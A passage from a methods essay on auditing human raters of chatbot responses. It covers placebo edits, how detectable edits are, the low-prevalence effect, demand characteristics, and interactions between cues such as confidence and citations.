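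Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, correct statistically for imperfect edits. They describe each text by an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content and style, and adjust for differences between the embeddings. But a good embedding also records the cue itself, so adjusting for all of it leaves nothing to compare. They therefore remove the part of the embedding that predicts the cue before adjusting for the rest. In simulations, this gave clearly better estimates than using the full embedding. The method could let an auditor keep natural responses on one side of each comparison, but it can only correct for differences that the embedding records.

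### Placebo edits

Neither method measures how much editing by itself changes a judge's ratings. Drug trials handle the equivalent problem by giving some patients a placebo. In an audit, a placebo edit rewords the text without changing the cue or the meaning.

Yang and colleagues tested this idea on language models. They took 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not matter and swapped the gender. As a placebo, they instead paraphrased one sentence, changing about as much text. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer after 14.9% of gender swaps and 14.1% of paraphrases, a difference that could easily be chance. A larger version changed its answer after 7.4% of gender swaps and 6.0% of paraphrases, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.038). Comparison with the placebo therefore removed nearly all of the apparent gender bias in both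 models, but not quite all of it in the larger one.

Yang and colleagues then revisited MedPerturb, a dataset of patient descriptions with edits to gender and style. An earlier study had used it to argue that such edits influence models more than they influence human experts. Yang and colleagues applied four kinds of edit to 100 descriptions and asked two Llama models three yes-or-no questions about each patient's care. They compared the edits with matched paraphrases on five measures of change, for a total of 120 tests. Only 5 remained significant after correction for the number of tests. All 5 were on the smaller model and involved adding expressive language, such as "really" and exclamations.

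With 100 descriptions and a strict threshold, these tests could have missed modest effects. Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the meaning, which would make the placebo too strong and hide real effects. Yang and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and they checked that their method can find an effect. When they swapped the gender and asked the smaller model whether the patient was male, its answer changed 87% of the time, 84 percentage points more than after a paraphrase.

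A placebo paraphrase that alters much less text than the edit would make the edit look more powerful than it is. On one of the three questions, the smaller model changed 6% of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5% of the text, and 14% when the paraphrase altered 60%. Repeating the same question is also an inadequate control. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed more answers than repetition did, but 12 of those 14 effects were not significant when compared with a paraphrase.

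All of this concerns models, and an audit of human raters usually measures something else. Yang and colleagues mostly counted how often answers changed, in either direction, while the tomato researcher counts how often raters prefer the confident twin. If a rewording makes raters switch at random, the switches cancel and she still gets 50%, so a placebo arm would matter to her only if rewording tends to make answers better or worse. The two measurements can give different results. When Yang and colleagues changed biographies from male to female, the model Qwen3-32B switched between "professor" and "nurse" only 0.7 points more often than after a paraphrase, but the swap consistently lowered the odds it gave to "professor", by about 40%.

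The confident edit in the tomato audit makes three small changes, deleting "probably" and "about" and replacing "should" with "will". A placebo arm could use an edit that also makes three small changes but keeps all the hedges: "The plant is probably low in nitrogen. A balanced fertiliser should green up the new leaves within about two weeks." The same person or model should write both edits. The raters who score confidence without knowing the versions should score the placebo too, because a model's paraphrase may often change the confidence by accident. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve meaning and certainty, about 40% of the paraphrases still shifted the certainty.

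One group of raters would compare originals with twins edited to sound more confident, and another would compare originals with placebos, which are reworded without adding confidence. Suppose the first group chooses the confident twin 58% of the time and the second chooses the placebo 53% of the time. Ordinary rewording would then explain about 3 of the confident twin's 8 points above 50%, and the other changes in the confident edit would explain about 5. Those 5 points would still include any effect of making a stronger claim, because the placebo does not make one.

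Adding a placebo arm requires many more judgments. With 1,000 independent judgments in each group, the margin of error on those 5 points is about 4.4, compared with 3.1 for the original 8. To get back to 3.1, the researcher would need about 2,000 judgments in each group, which brings the total to four times what she started with. An option that needs fewer judgments is to have raters compare the confident twin directly with the placebo. This cancels whatever the two edits share, as RATE does, but it does not measure how much editing alone affects raters' choices.

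Published audits of human preference raters seem to lack a sham condition, in which the dose of the cue is zero. The nearest equivalent is in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026), a study of AI judges that score edited images. Naming the model that supposedly made an image changed Gemini 3.5's ratings of how well the image followed its instructions by an average of 1.78 points on a 10-point scale. This is weak evidence of bias, because the benchmark for the sham condition was 1.75. People also saw 30 unlabelled sham images mixed in with others, but they were asked only whether the underlying edit had changed, not which image they preferred.

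In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, raters compared the twice-rewritten responses only with the versions that had more of the cue. Comparing them with the originals as well would have provided a human placebo arm. A twice-rewritten response is supposed to have the same level of the cue as the original, so any consistent preference between the two would come from the rewriting. This comparison would have required more judgments, but no new text.

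## Can raters tell that a response was edited, and does it matter?

A rater in the tomato audit could notice that someone had altered one of the answers, perhaps because a sentence reads oddly. She could also notice which cue differs, in this case confidence, or guess that the researcher expects people to choose the confident answer. None of these requires the others. For example, she might suspect an edit because the wording is clumsy but not know its purpose, or she might see that one answer sounds surer than the other without suspecting an edit.

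Detectability is how well raters can tell that someone edited a response, or which cue the editor changed. Better editing software makes the edit harder to notice but does little to hide the cue. The two tomato answers are both in flawless English, but they differ in only three places, so a rater who reads them side by side can spot the changed cue in seconds. Off-target changes, such as extra polish, add clues. In a natural pair, the answers differ in so many ways that confidence is less likely to stand out.

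### How well people spot edited text

Raw success rates overstate detection, because people who notice nothing still guess right some of the time. Suppose a share $d$ of raters detect the edit and everyone else picks at random among $k$ options. The share who answer correctly is then

$$P = d + \frac{1-d}{k}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = \frac{P - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

With two options, the proportion of raters who detect the edit is $d = 2P - 1$, where $P$ is how often raters pick out the edited text. If they pick it out 75% of the time, about half of them detect it.

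Automatic editing used to be easy to spot. *Perceptual Models of Machine-Edited Text* (Merkhofer, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) reports 14,400 judgments of sentences edited by six kinds of software. The sentences came from Reddit posts and scientific abstracts. For half of the judgments, people saw two versions of a sentence in its original context and chose the one that seemed more machine-altered. In 2,054 cases, one version was the unedited original, and people mistook it for the altered one 4.9% of the time. After correction for guessing, they detected about 90% of the edits.

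Some of that software was very crude, such as a program that only swapped letters. The best program translated each sentence into Portuguese and back. People mistook the original for the altered version in 10% of these comparisons for the Reddit text and 20% for the abstracts, which implies detection rates of about 80% and 60%. Merkhofer and colleagues also had little success using automatic measures of fluency to predict which edits would pass for originals. An auditor therefore can't rely on a fluency score to predict what raters will notice.

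Language models now edit far better than this. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) had the small model Llama 3.1 8B rewrite abstracts of machine learning papers or write new ones from the papers' text. They asked 33 readers, most with research experience in the field, whether each abstract was human-written, AI-edited or AI-generated. The readers were right in 35 of 98 cases (36%), compared with 33% expected from guessing. They labeled 18 of the 33 edited abstracts as AI-edited, but also 15 of the 32 human-written ones. However, they saw only one version of each abstract, which made the task harder than comparing two.

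*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) used a design closer to an edited pair. Twenty language researchers compared passages from papers with versions that GPT-3.5 had improved. Nobody asked them to look for AI writing, but most of the five interviewed afterwards said they had guessed which text was which. They relied on clues such as punctuation, sentence length and the number of references, and their guesses had limited accuracy. So raters may look for signs of editing without being asked, and may act on wrong guesses as well as right ones.

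Some people are much better than others at detecting AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, asked people whether articles of up to 1,000 words were written by a journalist or by GPT-4o. Four people who did not use language models for writing labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also about half of the human ones. Five people who often used them for writing caught 93% of the AI articles and mislabelled only about 3% of the human ones. They remained accurate when the AI articles were also paraphrased. The two groups were almost equally confident, averaging 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5, so raters' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have detected anything.

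These experts had longer texts than the readers of abstracts, and abstracts all sound rather alike. Their skill also had limits, since one of the five caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer model.

Professional raters read model output all day, so they may resemble the experts more than the novices. But the experts were distinguishing AI writing from human writing. In most audits a model wrote both responses, so raters would have to distinguish a model's first draft from its edited version. None of these studies tested that, or measured how often people can name the one cue that separates two near-identical answers, though that cue is probably the easiest thing to notice in an audit.

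### Planted faults and natural ones

Wu and Aji planted factual errors in answers and found that crowdworkers often overlooked them. That result applies to ordinary data only if naturally occurring errors are about as hard to spot.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, directly compares planted bugs with natural ones in computer code. Paid contractors planted bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and were supposed to check that an AI reviewer missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The natural bugs were faults that raters had pointed out during ordinary data collection for ChatGPT. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for human reviewers to catch.

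Natural bugs may be harder to catch than this result suggests, because the natural set included only bugs that a person had already caught, which left out the hardest ones. McAleese and colleagues also provide evidence that raters miss many natural faults. They had an AI critic review ChatGPT answers, mostly on subjects other than code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. Some of the 24% could be false alarms, since the critic sometimes invented faults, but the gap suggests that raters miss many faults in a single reading.

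Planted and natural faults also differ in kind. The researchers trained their critic mostly on planted bugs, and it learned to leave out of its critiques many types of error that were rare among those bugs. An audit could have a similar problem. An auditor who plants only wrong dates and false statistics learns how well raters catch those errors, but not how well they catch an answer that misunderstands the question.

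Checking the edits by eye may not reveal such differences. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo edit reading-comprehension passages and questions under guidelines that human writers had followed earlier. One type of edit changes which part of a sentence a "not" applies to. Sixteen language researchers then compared the model's edits with the human ones, judging whether they followed the guidelines. For most types of edit, they preferred the model's version at least as often as the human one, though there were only about 30 pairs of each type. But when Gill and colleagues tested language models on both sets, the AI-written set was generally easier, a difference that the researchers' comparison had not revealed.

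Gill and colleagues suspect that the side-by-side layout affected the verdicts. The model followed the guidelines more literally, and the human edits showed small flaws next to its versions that a reader might not have noticed in isolation. Edited pairs in an audit could likewise draw raters' attention to a difference they would otherwise overlook.

### When faults are rare

Raters may also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Psychologists have studied this low-prevalence effect in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists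 and airport screeners are prone to the effect too.

People could miss more rare targets because they see less well or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It assumes that each image gives the viewer some amount of evidence for a target, which varies randomly along a bell curve. Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the average evidence with and without a target. The criterion, $c$, is how much evidence the viewer requires, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

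$$\text{hit rate} = \Phi\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right), \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = \Phi\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right)$$

Suppose a rater marking factual errors has a sensitivity of 2. With a criterion of 0, she catches 84% of the faulty answers and wrongly flags 16% of the sound ones. If errors become rarer and her criterion rises to 0.5, she catches only 69% and wrongly flags 7%, although she can still tell faulty answers from sound ones as well as before. She can miss more errors without being careless. If only 5% of answers were faulty, a criterion of about 1.5 would give her the most correct judgments, but she would miss more than two-thirds of the faulty answers.

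*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and also found that people searching for rare targets used a much stricter criterion, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. The analysis may overestimate the shift in criterion, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

The shift was also larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right. Ordinary raters seldom get such feedback. In several recent experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, including one on spotting road hazards, the low-prevalence effect disappeared without feedback. In some experiments where people sorted items into categories without feedback, the effect reversed, and people counted more borderline cases as members of a category as its members became rarer.

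An audit with planted errors in half of its answers may therefore overstate how many errors raters catch in ordinary data, where errors are rarer, but the difference could be small if raters get no feedback. The criterion also matters less when a rater chooses between two answers, since she doesn't have to decide whether an error is present. But she still has to decide how long to look, and she may stop early or lose concentration if she expects to find nothing. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most missed rare targets to wandering attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. Nobody seems to have tested whether this applies to raters reading chatbot answers.

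### Do raters give researchers what they want?

Noticing an edit matters only if it changes which response raters choose. Orne argued in 1962 that volunteers often do change their behaviour, because they want the experiment to succeed and so try to work out its purpose and act accordingly. He called everything that gives the purpose away the experiment's "demand characteristics", including rumours, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. For example, people who take the same test before and after a treatment will realise that the researcher expects a change. An edited pair reveals the experiment's purpose in a similar way.

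One task in Orne's informal pilot studies was to add up pairs of numbers on some 2,000 sheets, with 224 sums on each. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before the subject did. People carried on for hours even when instructions told them to tear up each finished sheet. These studies had only three or four people per group, and they show that people obey instructions, not that they favour a hypothesis. Another study is more relevant because the predicted effect appeared only in people who could state the experimenter's hypothesis, though some of them may have inferred it from their own behaviour.

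The most direct test of this worry in online surveys found little to support it. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published political science experiments with more than 12,000 respondents. In one, people read about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some versions of the article stressed the group's right to free speech. Before each experiment, Mummolo and Peterson told randomly chosen respondents about its purpose, with anything from a hint to a plain statement of the hypothesis. On average, this did not change the results. Offering money for answers that fitted the hypothesis changed the results in some cases, but not detectably across all the experiments together.

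Many of these respondents came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where workers need clients' approval to keep getting work and so have a reason to please them. Paid raters are in a similar position, which is some reason to expect the result to carry over to them. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects.

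But respondents in such experiments usually see only one version of the material. Someone who reads one article about the rally and knows the hypothesis must still work out which version she has and what answer would support it. Mummolo and Peterson conclude that people have a limited ability to adjust their behaviour in this way. A rater comparing two tomato answers doesn't need that ability, because she can just click on the confident one.

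There is less evidence on designs that show one person several versions. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston recommended such designs in 2021 after finding little sign of distortion. A later paper on repeated measure designs in survey experiments points out that this advice rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly professional survey-takers. This may matter less for audits, since paid raters are professionals too.

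The reassuring results could also be due to inattention, since people who barely read the material can't act on its purpose. A blog post titled *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) contrasts Mummolo and Peterson's conclusion with this explanation, which it attributes to a researcher named Sood. If Sood is right, the result would carry over to hurried crowdworkers but perhaps not to careful raters. How carefully raters work can vary widely. Hosking and colleagues' raters typically spent less than three minutes on a pair of answers, while OpenAI's contractors took a median of about fifty minutes to review one piece of code.

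It is also unclear which answer a rater who is eager to please would choose. A paid rater may care less about a hypothesis than about following the client's guidelines. If she sees two answers that differ only in their hedges, she may think the pair tests whether she penalises overclaiming, and choose the hedged one. Orne expected a similar effect when a study's purpose is too obvious, because people then try so hard to be honest that they may overcorrect.

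I think a more serious problem than eagerness to please is that an edited pair leaves raters little else to judge.

When two responses differ only in how confident they sound, even a rater who doesn't want to help the researcher has to choose based on her opinion of confident language. With a natural pair, she might choose based on content and not consider confidence at all.

### What detection could do to the result

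Take an audit in which half the raters detect the edit, as in the 75% example above. Suppose these detectors choose the edited answer as the better one 80% of the time, for whatever reason, and the other raters choose it 50% of the time. The overall figure is

$$0.5 \times 80\% + 0.5 \times 50\% = 65\%$$

The auditor would report an isolated effect of 15 percentage points, although the cue had no effect on raters who didn't notice the edit. Detection can also hide an effect. Suppose the cue led raters who didn't notice the edit to choose the edited answer 65% of the time, but an equal number who noticed it distrusted the answer and chose it only 35% of the time. The overall figure would be 50%.

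If the same raters answer both questions, the auditor can try to separate the groups. In the first example, the results would look like this:

| Answer to "Which one was edited?" | Who gives it | Share of raters | Chose the edited answer as better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Detectors and lucky guessers | 75% | 70% |
| Wrong | Unlucky guessers | 25% | 50% |

Only raters who guess can be wrong, so the 50% in the bottom row estimates how raters choose when they detect nothing. Those who guess correctly should choose the same way. Removing them from the top row gives a rate for detectors of $(0.75 \times 70\% - 0.25 \times 50\%) / 0.5 = 80\%$.

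This calculation fails if raters base their guesses on their preferences. A rater with no idea which answer was edited may guess that it is the one she liked less. If every rater did this, everyone who guessed wrong would have preferred the edited answer, and the bottom row would show 100%. Akpinar and colleagues raise a similar possibility about their readers, who may have judged an abstract by its supposed author or inferred the author from the abstract's quality.

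Even a clear difference between raters who detect the edit and those who don't would not prove that detection changed anyone's choice. Those who detect it may be careful readers who respond more strongly to confidence in any setting. To test whether detection affects choices, the auditor could tell a random half of her raters which answer was edited and compare their choices with those of the other half.

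Akpinar and colleagues told about half of their readers how each abstract had been produced, and later asked everyone to choose among all three versions. Informed readers chose the AI-edited abstract 55% of the time, while the others showed no significant preference. Each group made only about 100 choices, so the study could have missed a modest preference among uninformed readers. Other experiments they cite found that people liked AI-written answers less once they knew the source. Knowing about an edit can therefore change people's choices, but an auditor can't assume it will make them favour the edited version.

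Cues also work partly because raters notice them. A rater who notices that an answer sounds confident, and rewards it for that, may do the same in ordinary data. The result is misleading only to the extent that she notices the confidence, or gives it weight, because a hedged version of the same answer is beside it.

### Measuring and reducing detectability

Asking raters at the end whether they noticed anything is a weak check. Orne described a "pact of ignorance", in which participants suspect that knowing too much will disqualify them, and researchers don't want to lose those participants' data. Asking which response was edited avoids some of this problem because the question has a right answer. The auditor can ask a separate group, so that the question doesn't alert the raters whose preferences she is measuring. She needs a fair number of judgments, because even with 100 independent judgments,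 75% of them correct, the share of raters who detected the edit could be anywhere from about 33% to 67%.

To measure whether raters notice a change in confidence, a researcher can ask them to pick the main difference between the answers from a list of eight features. If 65% choose confidence, correcting for guessing gives a detection rate of 60%. The test should also include placebo pairs, because some raters may choose confidence regardless of what was edited.

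Mummolo and Peterson's method of giving different groups opposite expectations would work well for testing whether raters respond to what the auditor expects. She could tell one random group that she expects people to prefer confident answers, tell another that she expects the reverse, and tell a third nothing. If the first two groups choose the confident answer 60% and 56% of the time, even stating the expectation outright shifts choices by only a few points, and an unstated expectation probably matters less.

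A researcher can also make the edit less noticeable by never showing the two versions together. Half the raters would compare the confident answer about tomatoes with a separately written answer to the same question, and the other half would compare the hedged version with that same separate answer. The difference between the two versions' win rates gives the effect of the edit. Like adding a placebo arm, this requires about four times as many judgments as comparing the versions directly, for the same precision. Each rater should also see only a few of these comparisons, scattered among natural pairs, because someone who sees a suspiciously confident answer every time may still work out what the study is about.

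## Why can a cue's effect change when other cues are present?

Neither version of the tomato answer cites a source. If both had ended with a link to a university's gardening guide, raters might have cared less about which version sounded surer, because the link would have given them another reason to believe either one. Two cues interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. When they do, a single-factor audit measures a cue's effect only at the levels the other cues happen to have.

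### A choice model with two cues

Let $c$ be 1 if a response sounds confident and 0 if it hedges, and let $s$ be 1 if it cites sources and 0 if it doesn't. Let $q$ stand for everything else that raters value in the response, which I'll shorten to "quality". Suppose the response's score is $q + \beta_c c + \beta_s s + \gamma cs$, where $\gamma$ is the interaction. Under the scoring rule given earlier, the log-odds that a rater chooses A over B (the logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B) equal the difference between the two scores:

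$$\log\frac{\Pr(A)}{\Pr(B)} = (q_A - q_B) + \beta_c(c_A - c_B) + \beta_s(s_A - s_B) + \gamma(c_A s_A - c_B s_B)$$

In an edited pair, A is the confident twin and B the hedged one. They have the same quality and the same citations, so most of the formula cancels and leaves $\beta_c + \gamma s$. Suppose that $\beta_c$ is 0.8 and $\gamma$ is −0.6. The audit then gives one of two results:

| Citations | Confidence adds (log-odds) | Confident version wins | Isolated effect |
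|---|---|---|---|
| In neither version | 0.8 | 69% | 19 points |
| In both versions | 0.2 | 55% | 5 points |

An auditor who tested only answers without citations would report an effect of 19 points, and she couldn't tell from her data that the effect falls to 5 points when citations are present. If three quarters of real responses have citations, the confident version wins about 58% of the time on average, an effect of about 8 points.

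She could get that average without knowing about the interaction by drawing her original answers at random from the developer's output, because three quarters of her edited pairs would then have citations. But the average would hold only for that developer. If another company's models cited sources in one answer out of ten, the confident version would win about 68% of the time with the same raters.

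### A smaller effect without an interaction

Now suppose that there is no interaction, so confidence adds 0.8 to every response. Like the 0.32 in the earlier example, this is worth fewer percentage points when the responses differ in quality. For simplicity, say that the quality gap in natural pairs is always 2 log-odds, in favour of either response equally often:

| Quality compared with the other response | Wins if equally confident | Wins if more confident | Gain |
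|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, as in an edited pair | 50% | 69% | 19 points |
| Better by 2 | 88% | 94% | 6 points |
| Worse by 2 | 12% | 23% | 11 points |

Across the uneven pairs, the more confident response wins an average of about 59% of the time instead of 69%. This drop, which I'll call dilution, occurs because quality already determines most of the choices.

Dilution and the interaction give nearly the same win rate here, 59% and 58%, but they affect training differently. With dilution, a reward model that scores quality accurately would still learn to add 0.8 for confidence, so tuning would push the chatbot towards confidence as strongly as the audit suggested. A developer would therefore be wrong to dismiss the 9-point effect in ordinary data as small. A reward model that captured the interaction would add only 0.2 for confidence to an answer with citations.

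Dilution and interaction also need different remedies. To allow for dilution, the auditor can convert 69% back into 0.8 and calculate its effect at the quality gaps found in real pairs. She could also measure the diluted effect directly by comparing each twin with a separately written answer. If all her edited answers lack citations, neither step corrects for an interaction, because 0.8 is wrong for the three quarters of real responses that have citations. She also needs edited pairs with citations.

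The interaction and the quality gaps can occur together, in which case the more confident response would win only about 54% of the time and the original 19 points would shrink to 4.

### Whether cues interact depends on the scale

In the dilution example, confidence and quality interact in percentage points but not in log-odds. Confidence raises the win rate by 19, 6 or 11 points, depending on the quality gap. A cue can also have a constant effect in percentage points but not in log-odds. If it raises one win rate from 50% to 60% and another from 85% to 95%, it adds 10 points both times, but 0.41 log-odds in the first case and 1.21 in the second.

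*Precise Answers to Vague Questions* calls an interaction "removable" if it appears or disappears with the choice of scale. It lists yes-or-no outcomes and rating scales with a floor or ceiling among the cases where this matters. The underlying point comes from the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus, who argued in 1978 that a response probability is interesting only for what it reveals about something unobserved, such as the strength of a memory. A researcher must therefore specify how the two are related before interpreting an interaction. In an audit for a developer, the unobserved quantity is the response's score, because that is what the reward model learns. This favours log-odds if the scoring rule is roughly right.

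A statistical model that doesn't suit the outcome's scale can also produce spurious interactions, as Domingue et al. (2022) warn. But some interactions remain under any change of scale that keeps the scores in order. *Buy three but get only two* distinguishes these from interactions that two additive effects and a nonlinear scale could produce. For example, if confidence helps answers without citations and hurts answers with them, no such change of scale can remove the reversal.

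Edited pairs avoid part of this problem. The two answers in a pair are identical apart from the edit, so if confidence had no effect, the win rate would be 50% with or without citations. The difference between 69% and 55% therefore can't come from other differences within the pairs, but it could come from inattention. If half the raters stopped reading the longer, cited answers and clicked at random, a 69% win rate would fall to just under 60%, and the effects of all other cues would shrink in the same proportion.

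### How one cue can change the effect of another

One cue may mask another by doing the same job. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* has the closest real match to the example of confidence and citations. Each of its 308 participants answered eight factual questions with help from an AI. The AI's answer was right or wrong, came with or without an explanation, and came with or without links to sources, and each participant saw all eight combinations. They rated from 1 to 7 how well the AI had justified its answer. For correct answers, the average ratings were:

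| | No explanation | Explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sources | 2.58 | 5.52 | 2.94 |
| Sources | 4.45 | 5.99 | 1.54 |

An explanation raised the average rating about half as much when the answer already had sources. Some of this reduction, which looks like masking, was unavoidable because the scale stops at 7, and a gain of 2.94 on top of 4.45 would have brought the average to 7.39.

Participants' confidence in their own final answers is better evidence. An explanation raised it by 0.71 without sources but by only 0.33 with them, although the scale had ample room for the full 0.71 increase. The researchers found significant interactions between explanations and sources on all the self-reported measures, but reported none for whether participants adopted the AI's answer.

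People may also use one cue as evidence about something they can't see, and rely on the cue less once they can see that thing directly. Peterson (2017) illustrates this with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two profiles whose attributes the researcher sets at random. The 1,059 participants chose between hypothetical election candidates, and always saw each candidate's party along with one to nine other facts.

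De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, used these data to estimate how much sharing a voter's party helps a candidate. The advantage was 62 percentage points if voters saw each of the other facts 20% of the time, and 38 points if they saw each one 80% of the time. Most of the drop came from seeing the candidates' positions on abortion and government spending, and hardly any from seeing their age. Voters seem to have used party partly as a clue to policy. Raters who can't check an answer may similarly treat confidence as a clue to accuracy, and need it less when they have sources.

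However, dilution could explain part of Peterson's result. Voters care about abortion policy, so showing it gives them another reason to prefer one candidate. This would reduce the effect of party in percentage points even if voters never used party as a clue.

Two cues together can also suggest a motive that neither suggests alone. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot. It either adapted its opinions to the user's or kept giving both sides, and it was either full of praise or neutral in tone. Participants rated how authentic it seemed, on a 7-point scale:

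| | Gave both sides | Adapted to the user | Effect of adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 3.71 | 4.09 | +0.38 |
| Praise | 4.03 | 3.55 | −0.48 |

Adapting to the user made the neutral chatbot seem more authentic and the flattering one less so. Sun and Wang suggest that people take one friendly signal at face value but suspect a strategy when they see several. An audit of agreement would find opposite effects depending on the tone of its responses, and these effects could cancel out if it mixed tones. That might be one reason raters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study chose the sycophantic version only about half the time, though nobody has tested this.

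The evidence for the reversal is fairly weak. The interaction was significant (p = 0.033), but each average has a standard error of about 0.2, so neither the gain nor the loss is clearly different from zero on its own. Participants also rated the flattering chatbot as only slightly more complimentary than the neutral one (4.97 versus 4.81).

Cues may also fit together or clash. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people read experts' advice on a flood-protection budget and then talked to a chatbot that argued against it. Some chatbots were warm, with praise and emojis. Some tailored their explanations to the participant's job, studies or hobbies. The researchers measured persuasion by how far participants' confidence in the experts fell on a 100-point scale.

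Warmth alone and tailoring alone each made the chatbot about 7 points less persuasive than the plain version. If these effects had added up, a chatbot with both would have been about 14 points less persuasive. The actual difference was 3.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references suit a warm speaker but seem odd from a neutral one. Length can't explain the interaction, because tailoring added about the same number of words with and without warmth.

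The interaction did not appear in participants' decisions. In every condition, 38% to 44% of participants switched from approving the budget to rejecting it, and warmth, tailoring and their combination had no detectable effect. This matters for preference raters because their main task is to choose, and cues can interact in what people report without interacting in what they choose.

Two cues together can also have a larger effect than either cue alone. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) varied a chatbot's design characteristics and its sociability. Each made the chatbot seem more human by itself, and the two together had the largest effect. Each cue may still have added less when the other was present, as explanations and sources did, so this result doesn't rule out masking.

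Limited attention could produce interactions even if raters' tastes are simple. A rater with three minutes for two long answers may look at the headings and citations and never notice a missing "probably". *Beyond the breaking point?* (Bansak et al., 2019) found that showing many attributes in conjoint experiments only modestly increased satisficing (settling for an adequate answer without weighing everything). The main results stayed generally stable. But conjoint profiles usually list each attribute separately, whereas a rater has to find the hedges in a page of prose.

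### Few experiments cross two cues

No published experiment appears to vary two cues in edited pairs and ask human raters which response they prefer. The chatbot experiments above come closest, but they measured trust, persuasion or perceived quality, usually after a participant had seen one version. Other experiments crossed a single cue with the correctness of the answer. *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, for example, combined correct and incorrect health information with bold or plain text and measured trust. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) crossed correctness with high or low displayed confidence, using questions on gardening, mathematics and medicine.

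Researchers can also mistake the results of separate significance tests for evidence of an interaction. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judged comments that did or did not contain a logical fallacy, with or without a label saying whether a human or an AI had written them. A fallacy significantly changed people's confidence in their judgments only when there was no label. This does not establish that labels masked the fallacy, because an effect can be significant in one condition and just short of significance in another even when the true effects are equal. Establishing that requires testing the difference between the effects, which takes many more judgments than testing either one.

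Regressions on ordinary preference data can't show whether a cue's effect changes when other cues are present if they simply add up the effects of each cue. *MedArena* (2026), which studies clinicians' preferences, and *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) both use regressions of this kind.

### Weighting by what models actually write

When a cue has many different effects, a researcher needs a principled way to average them. In conjoint research, the usual summary is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the average change in the probability that people choose a profile when one attribute changes and the others stay fixed, averaged over the joint distribution of those other attributes. For confidence, this is

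$$\text{AMCE} = \sum_z \Big[\Pr(\text{chosen} \mid c=1, z) - \Pr(\text{chosen} \mid c=0, z)\Big]\Pr(z)$$

Here $z$ covers all the other features of the response and all the features of its competitor. The result depends on $\Pr(z)$, the weight that each combination of these features receives. De la Cuesta and colleagues distinguish the uniform AMCE, which weights every combination equally, from the population AMCE, which weights each combination by how common it is in the setting of interest. In their review of political science articles from 2014 to 2018, 88% used uniform weights.

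In the citation example, confidence adds 19 points without citations and 5 with them. The uniform AMCE weights both cases equally and is 12 points. If three quarters of responses have citations, the population AMCE is about 8.5. An audit that uses only uncited answers gets 19. For an audit, the natural-mix effect is close to the population AMCE.

The choice of weights can change a substantive conclusion. Ono and Burden (2019) asked 1,583 people to choose between two hypothetical political candidates, ten times each. The candidates varied in 13 attributes, and every level of each attribute was equally likely. Being a woman lowered a presidential candidate's chance of being chosen by 2.42 percentage points, but a congressional candidate's by only 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. Ono and Burden concluded that voters discriminate against women mostly in presidential elections.

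Many of these candidates were unlike any real politician. Two-thirds of the Republicans were neutral on abortion or in favour of abortion rights, but this was true of only 3 of the 296 actual Republican legislators whom de la Cuesta and colleagues classified. They recalculated the effects using the characteristics of real members of Congress:

| Effect of being a woman, congressional candidates | Percentage points | 95% interval |
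|---|---|---|
| Uniform profiles | −0.09 | −1.71 to 1.48 |
| Realistic Republican profiles | −1.98 | −3.54 to −0.42 |
| Realistic Democratic profiles | +5.69 | 4.13 to 7.25 |

The near-zero average had hidden a penalty for Republican women and an advantage for Democratic women.

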